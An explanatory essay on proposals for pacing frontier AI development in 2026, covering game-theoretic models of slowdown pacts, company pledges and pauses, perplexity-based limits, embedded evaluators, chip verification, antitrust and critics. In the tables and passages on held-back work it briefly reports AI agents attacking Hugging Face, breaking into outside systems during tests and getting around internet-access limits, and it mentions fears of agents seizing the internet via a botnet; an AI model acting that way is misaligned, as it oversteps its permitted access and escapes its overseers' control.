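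With the same invented numbers, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive.

| Effective hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |

A pact is therefore fragile when the danger is only just large enough to justify it. If each company can see the other's unreleased models, the delay shrinks and pacing becomes easier to sustain. This version of the model also assumes that only released AI models can cause a disaster, which is too optimistic because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

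Fudenberg and Koh's result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' apparently opposite finding that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep choosing, so each knows the other can punish it for racing. Publishing test scores without any agreement may therefore increase risk-taking in a close race, while the same scores could help to sustain an agreement.

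### A third company, or a hundredth

In the model, the danger depends only on the most capable AI, so a single company racing at the front would undo the restraint of all the others. A pact to slow down is therefore more likely to fail the more members it has. If each member has a 99% chance of keeping to the pact, independently of the rest, the chance that it holds is 98% with two companies, 90% with ten and 37% with a hundred.

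Companies that are far behind need not join immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, which adds no danger because the leader is already more capable. But others catch up sooner when the leader slows down, so a pact has to keep adding members. Perhaps ten companies can now train a model near the frontier, and an agreement among that many would be difficult but not hopeless. If falling costs brought a hundred companies to the same level, reaching an agreement would be close to hopeless.

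Real companies also disagree about the size of the hazard, whereas both companies in the model know it. If one company puts it at 10% a year and another at 2%, the second sees no reason to slow down and may suspect the first of exaggerating. An agreement to slow down also does little about misuse of models that people have already downloaded, however many companies sign it.

### What developers promised

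OpenAI made the most generous promise in its 2018 charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival met those conditions. A rival that merely has a better model, as Anthropic did in October 2026, does not trigger the promise.

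Anthropic used to promise that it would slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that includes this change and deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

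Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict that Anthropic would drop its pledge at all but the highest levels of hazard, since a company that slows down alone loses more than it gains. Dropping it is still a bad sign for promises in general, because a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next commitment can see how long the company kept the last one.

By the summer the leading companies agreed at least on testing. In July Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published remarkably similar proposals within five weeks. Later that month employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. More than 1,300 people had signed it by September. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune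 (2026) that many signatories he had talked to wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

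Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models show many of the faults researchers need to study. Researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels and used that time well.

His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

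Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither reply fully endorsed the plan.

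Musk's alternative, in which a company keeps developing models but stops releasing them, could make pacing harder. It would protect the public from misuse for a while, but it would also hide more of the company's progress, and the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model are most tempted to cheat when progress is hidden.

### What developers held back

Companies did hold some work back in 2026.

| Month | Developer | What it held back | What came before |
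|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of its training, for two weeks | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Some riskier training and outside hacking tests, for several weeks | Its models broke into outside systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Other training and tool use by its most capable models | An agent got around limits on its internet access |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse in safety tests |
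| November | Anthropic | Training of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic's in August, followed failures in the companies' own systems, which would give a company reason to stop even if it had no rivals. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI gave up the release of Astra's successor because of its test results. That decision put OpenAI at a disadvantage in a close race, so safety can sometimes outweigh speed, but it was not part of an agreement with a competitor.

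Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of restraint. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the delay on 30 November, the day Amodei published a second essay. The company had moved the start of *pretraining* from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building stronger models to projects such as alignment. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, it also postponed the general release of some advanced models and promised to extend the training delay if its safety work had not progressed enough by January.

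A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei says, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic acted alone, and the length of the delay depends on its own progress, not on what OpenAI or Google does.

Developers kept releasing frontier models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan attack on the plan, notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports a METR finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. When CNBC asked about the new releases, an Anthropic manager replied, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

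By early December 2026, developers had shown that they would stop after an accident, and one had shown that it would wait even when no accident had occurred, but no two developers had publicly agreed to wait for each other.

### A limit that everyone can measure

Companies cannot keep to a common limit unless they can tell when they have reached it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. OpenAI reports its logarithm,

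log-perplexity = −average of ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 37% would score 0.99, and one that always gave it 50% would score 0.69.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with particular scores.

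| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason productively step by step |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative work in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answer long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

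Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none will pass until they can monitor AI much better. One possible condition for passing it is having a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He has not named the score. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities may appear, and Exame stresses that it is not the proposed limit.

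Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total score of 390. If one divides the page into 500 tokens and the other into 600, they score 0.78 and 0.65 per token. If companies had to stop when their score fell below 0.70, only the second model's company would have to stop. Measuring perplexity per character would remove this problem, but the companies would also need a common test, and OpenAI's figures come from its private code.

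A more serious weakness is that perplexity misses what happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges these gaps and would combine perplexity with other measures. Perplexity does have one advantage over a limit on computing power, since a company's score would still fall if it found a more efficient way to train.

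The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer accepting the proposal. Publishing its scores did put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because competitors can now see more clearly where it stands.

In his second essay, Amodei proposes a limit that is easier to check, a waiting period before a newly trained model that advances the frontier may help build more powerful successors. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Amodei would like a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which would give people time to examine each model before it speeds up the next. If training took three months and each generation needed the previous one's help, companies could produce about four generations a year with no wait, three and a half with a 14-day wait, and two with a 90-day wait.

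A rule based on dates is simpler than one based on perplexity scores, but someone still has to decide when a model is finished and whether it advances the frontier. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, but a method for understanding a model better may also help make it stronger. An outsider would have to see the work to tell whether it was safety research or an effort to make the model stronger.

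### Seeing inside a rival's laboratory

In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, embedded evaluators could shorten the delay before a rival learns of cheating. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would monitor training, test finished models, and report incidents and broken promises. This works only if they are free to tell the rival or a regulator quickly, because a report released six months later with the important parts blacked out would do little to deter cheating.

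Companies have already given evaluators less access than promised. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, evaluators could not see everything that an employee could, because the companies wanted to protect trade secrets. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A company has good commercial reasons for secrecy, but secrecy would also help it hide cheating.

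Evaluators cannot monitor a data centre that nobody has told them about or discovered. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, proposes building verification into AI chips. Each chip would carry a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what kind of work the chip had done, or enforce agreed rules on what the chip did next.

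Rival states would need to trust the processor. They could design it together and justify every choice, which would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce. Or each side could supply its own processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest this duplication might raise the extra cost from perhaps 5% to 10%.

Inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished chips in detail, perhaps one in a thousand. The chance of sampling at least one altered chip would be about 10% if somebody slipped 100 into production, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Sampling would therefore be good at exposing preparations for a large secret training run but poor at preventing theft, because a single compromised chip might be enough to extract a model.

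States would also need a register of chip factories, data centres and powerful chips, including those made without the second processor. Otherwise a company could stockpile old chips and train on them in secret. Aarne and Petrie accept that small numbers of chips would go unregistered, and think this is tolerable because the most powerful models need so many. Unregistered chips would matter more as training became cheaper. They expect that states could introduce a basic version fairly quickly and that very high assurance would take longer, but neither would be ready in time for a company that wants to slow down in January.

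### Permission to cooperate

American competition law may forbid rival AI developers from agreeing to slow down. If companies agree to delay their products, customers have fewer choices, and a court may treat the agreement as a cartel. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that a coordinated pause may be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the form of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust problems.

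Lawfare has also published proposals for laws that would protect responsible cooperation. Even without new laws, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say that they would weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Companies with a specific plan could also request a *business review letter*, described in ProMarket, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. During the Covid pandemic, the department quickly issued several for medical suppliers who wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. Such a letter does not rule out a later prosecution, but it makes one much less likely.

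Sharing a test for dangerous biology would probably be easier to defend than agreeing not to train a model until June. A law imposing the same waiting period on every company would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies would be following a rule rather than making a deal with each other. That may be one reason Amodei turned to legislation in November. In September he had wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily while laws were on their way.

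### Companies that do not sign

A law also binds companies that would never volunteer. Anthropic's June framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These thresholds would exclude almost every start-up. Anthropic proposes reviewing them at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

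A company below the limits could still build something dangerous with an efficient new method, or publish a model that others then improve. Lowering the limits would catch more such cases, but companies with little money to spare would then have to pay for tests and reports. Lawfare notes that start-ups already dispute whether revenue-based exemptions spare them the burden.

Foreign developers are the larger gap, because an American law could not make a Chinese company like Moonshot wait 90 days. In the theory, this does not matter while Chinese developers are behind, since the leader sets the level of danger. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American developers waited 90 days with each generation of models and Chinese developers never waited, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a one-year lead after four. An American speed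 limit could therefore work for a while without China, but not indefinitely.

### Who might gain from going slower

Some opponents think pacing is a way for rich companies to keep their position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued in response to Amodei's second essay that regulation for companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but didn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. Mark Zuckerberg responded to the September essay by saying that developers should police themselves without forming a cartel.

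David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, had criticized Amodei on similar grounds in August, accusing him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, but that this is very different from leaving only one or a few companies.

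As with limits on access, the effect on incumbents depends on the rule. A waiting period for only the most capable models would delay the leaders. Critics have a stronger argument when they say that a speed limit helps whichever large company is behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down and its rival catches up, so a company in second place has a selfish reason to ask for a speed limit.

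The timing of Anthropic's announcement also made critics suspicious. Freedom Bunker points out that the company's late-October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, to protect its model weights from theft. Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei presented the delay as part of pacing. The delay may have served both purposes, and it gives people more time to work on safety whatever the motive. But a rival cannot be sure that Anthropic gave up anything, since its schedule may already have been late, and this makes the delay less useful as a signal of good faith.

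Others fear that China would overtake developers that slowed down. Amodei replies that the chip controls and action against distillation he already favours, along with better protection against theft, would preserve enough of a lead to allow reasonable precautions. Thezvi agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially when judged by whether Chinese developers could push the frontier forward themselves. A developer that relies on copying the leader would also slow down somewhat when the leader did.

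That reply makes an agreement with China harder to reach, because Beijing is unlikely to see a plan that also cuts off its chip supply as a shared safety project. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

Other critics think pacing is too weak. Thezvi doubts that required tests and risk reports would stop a determined company, because it could write a report that satisfied the law and still go ahead. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block a model, which would help if they were willing to use it against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Thezvi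 wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Under a ban, regulators would not have to set a new limit for each generation of AI. They would still need to define what the ban covered, find secret projects and deal with developers abroad, and a company that broke the ban would face no competition from those that obeyed it.
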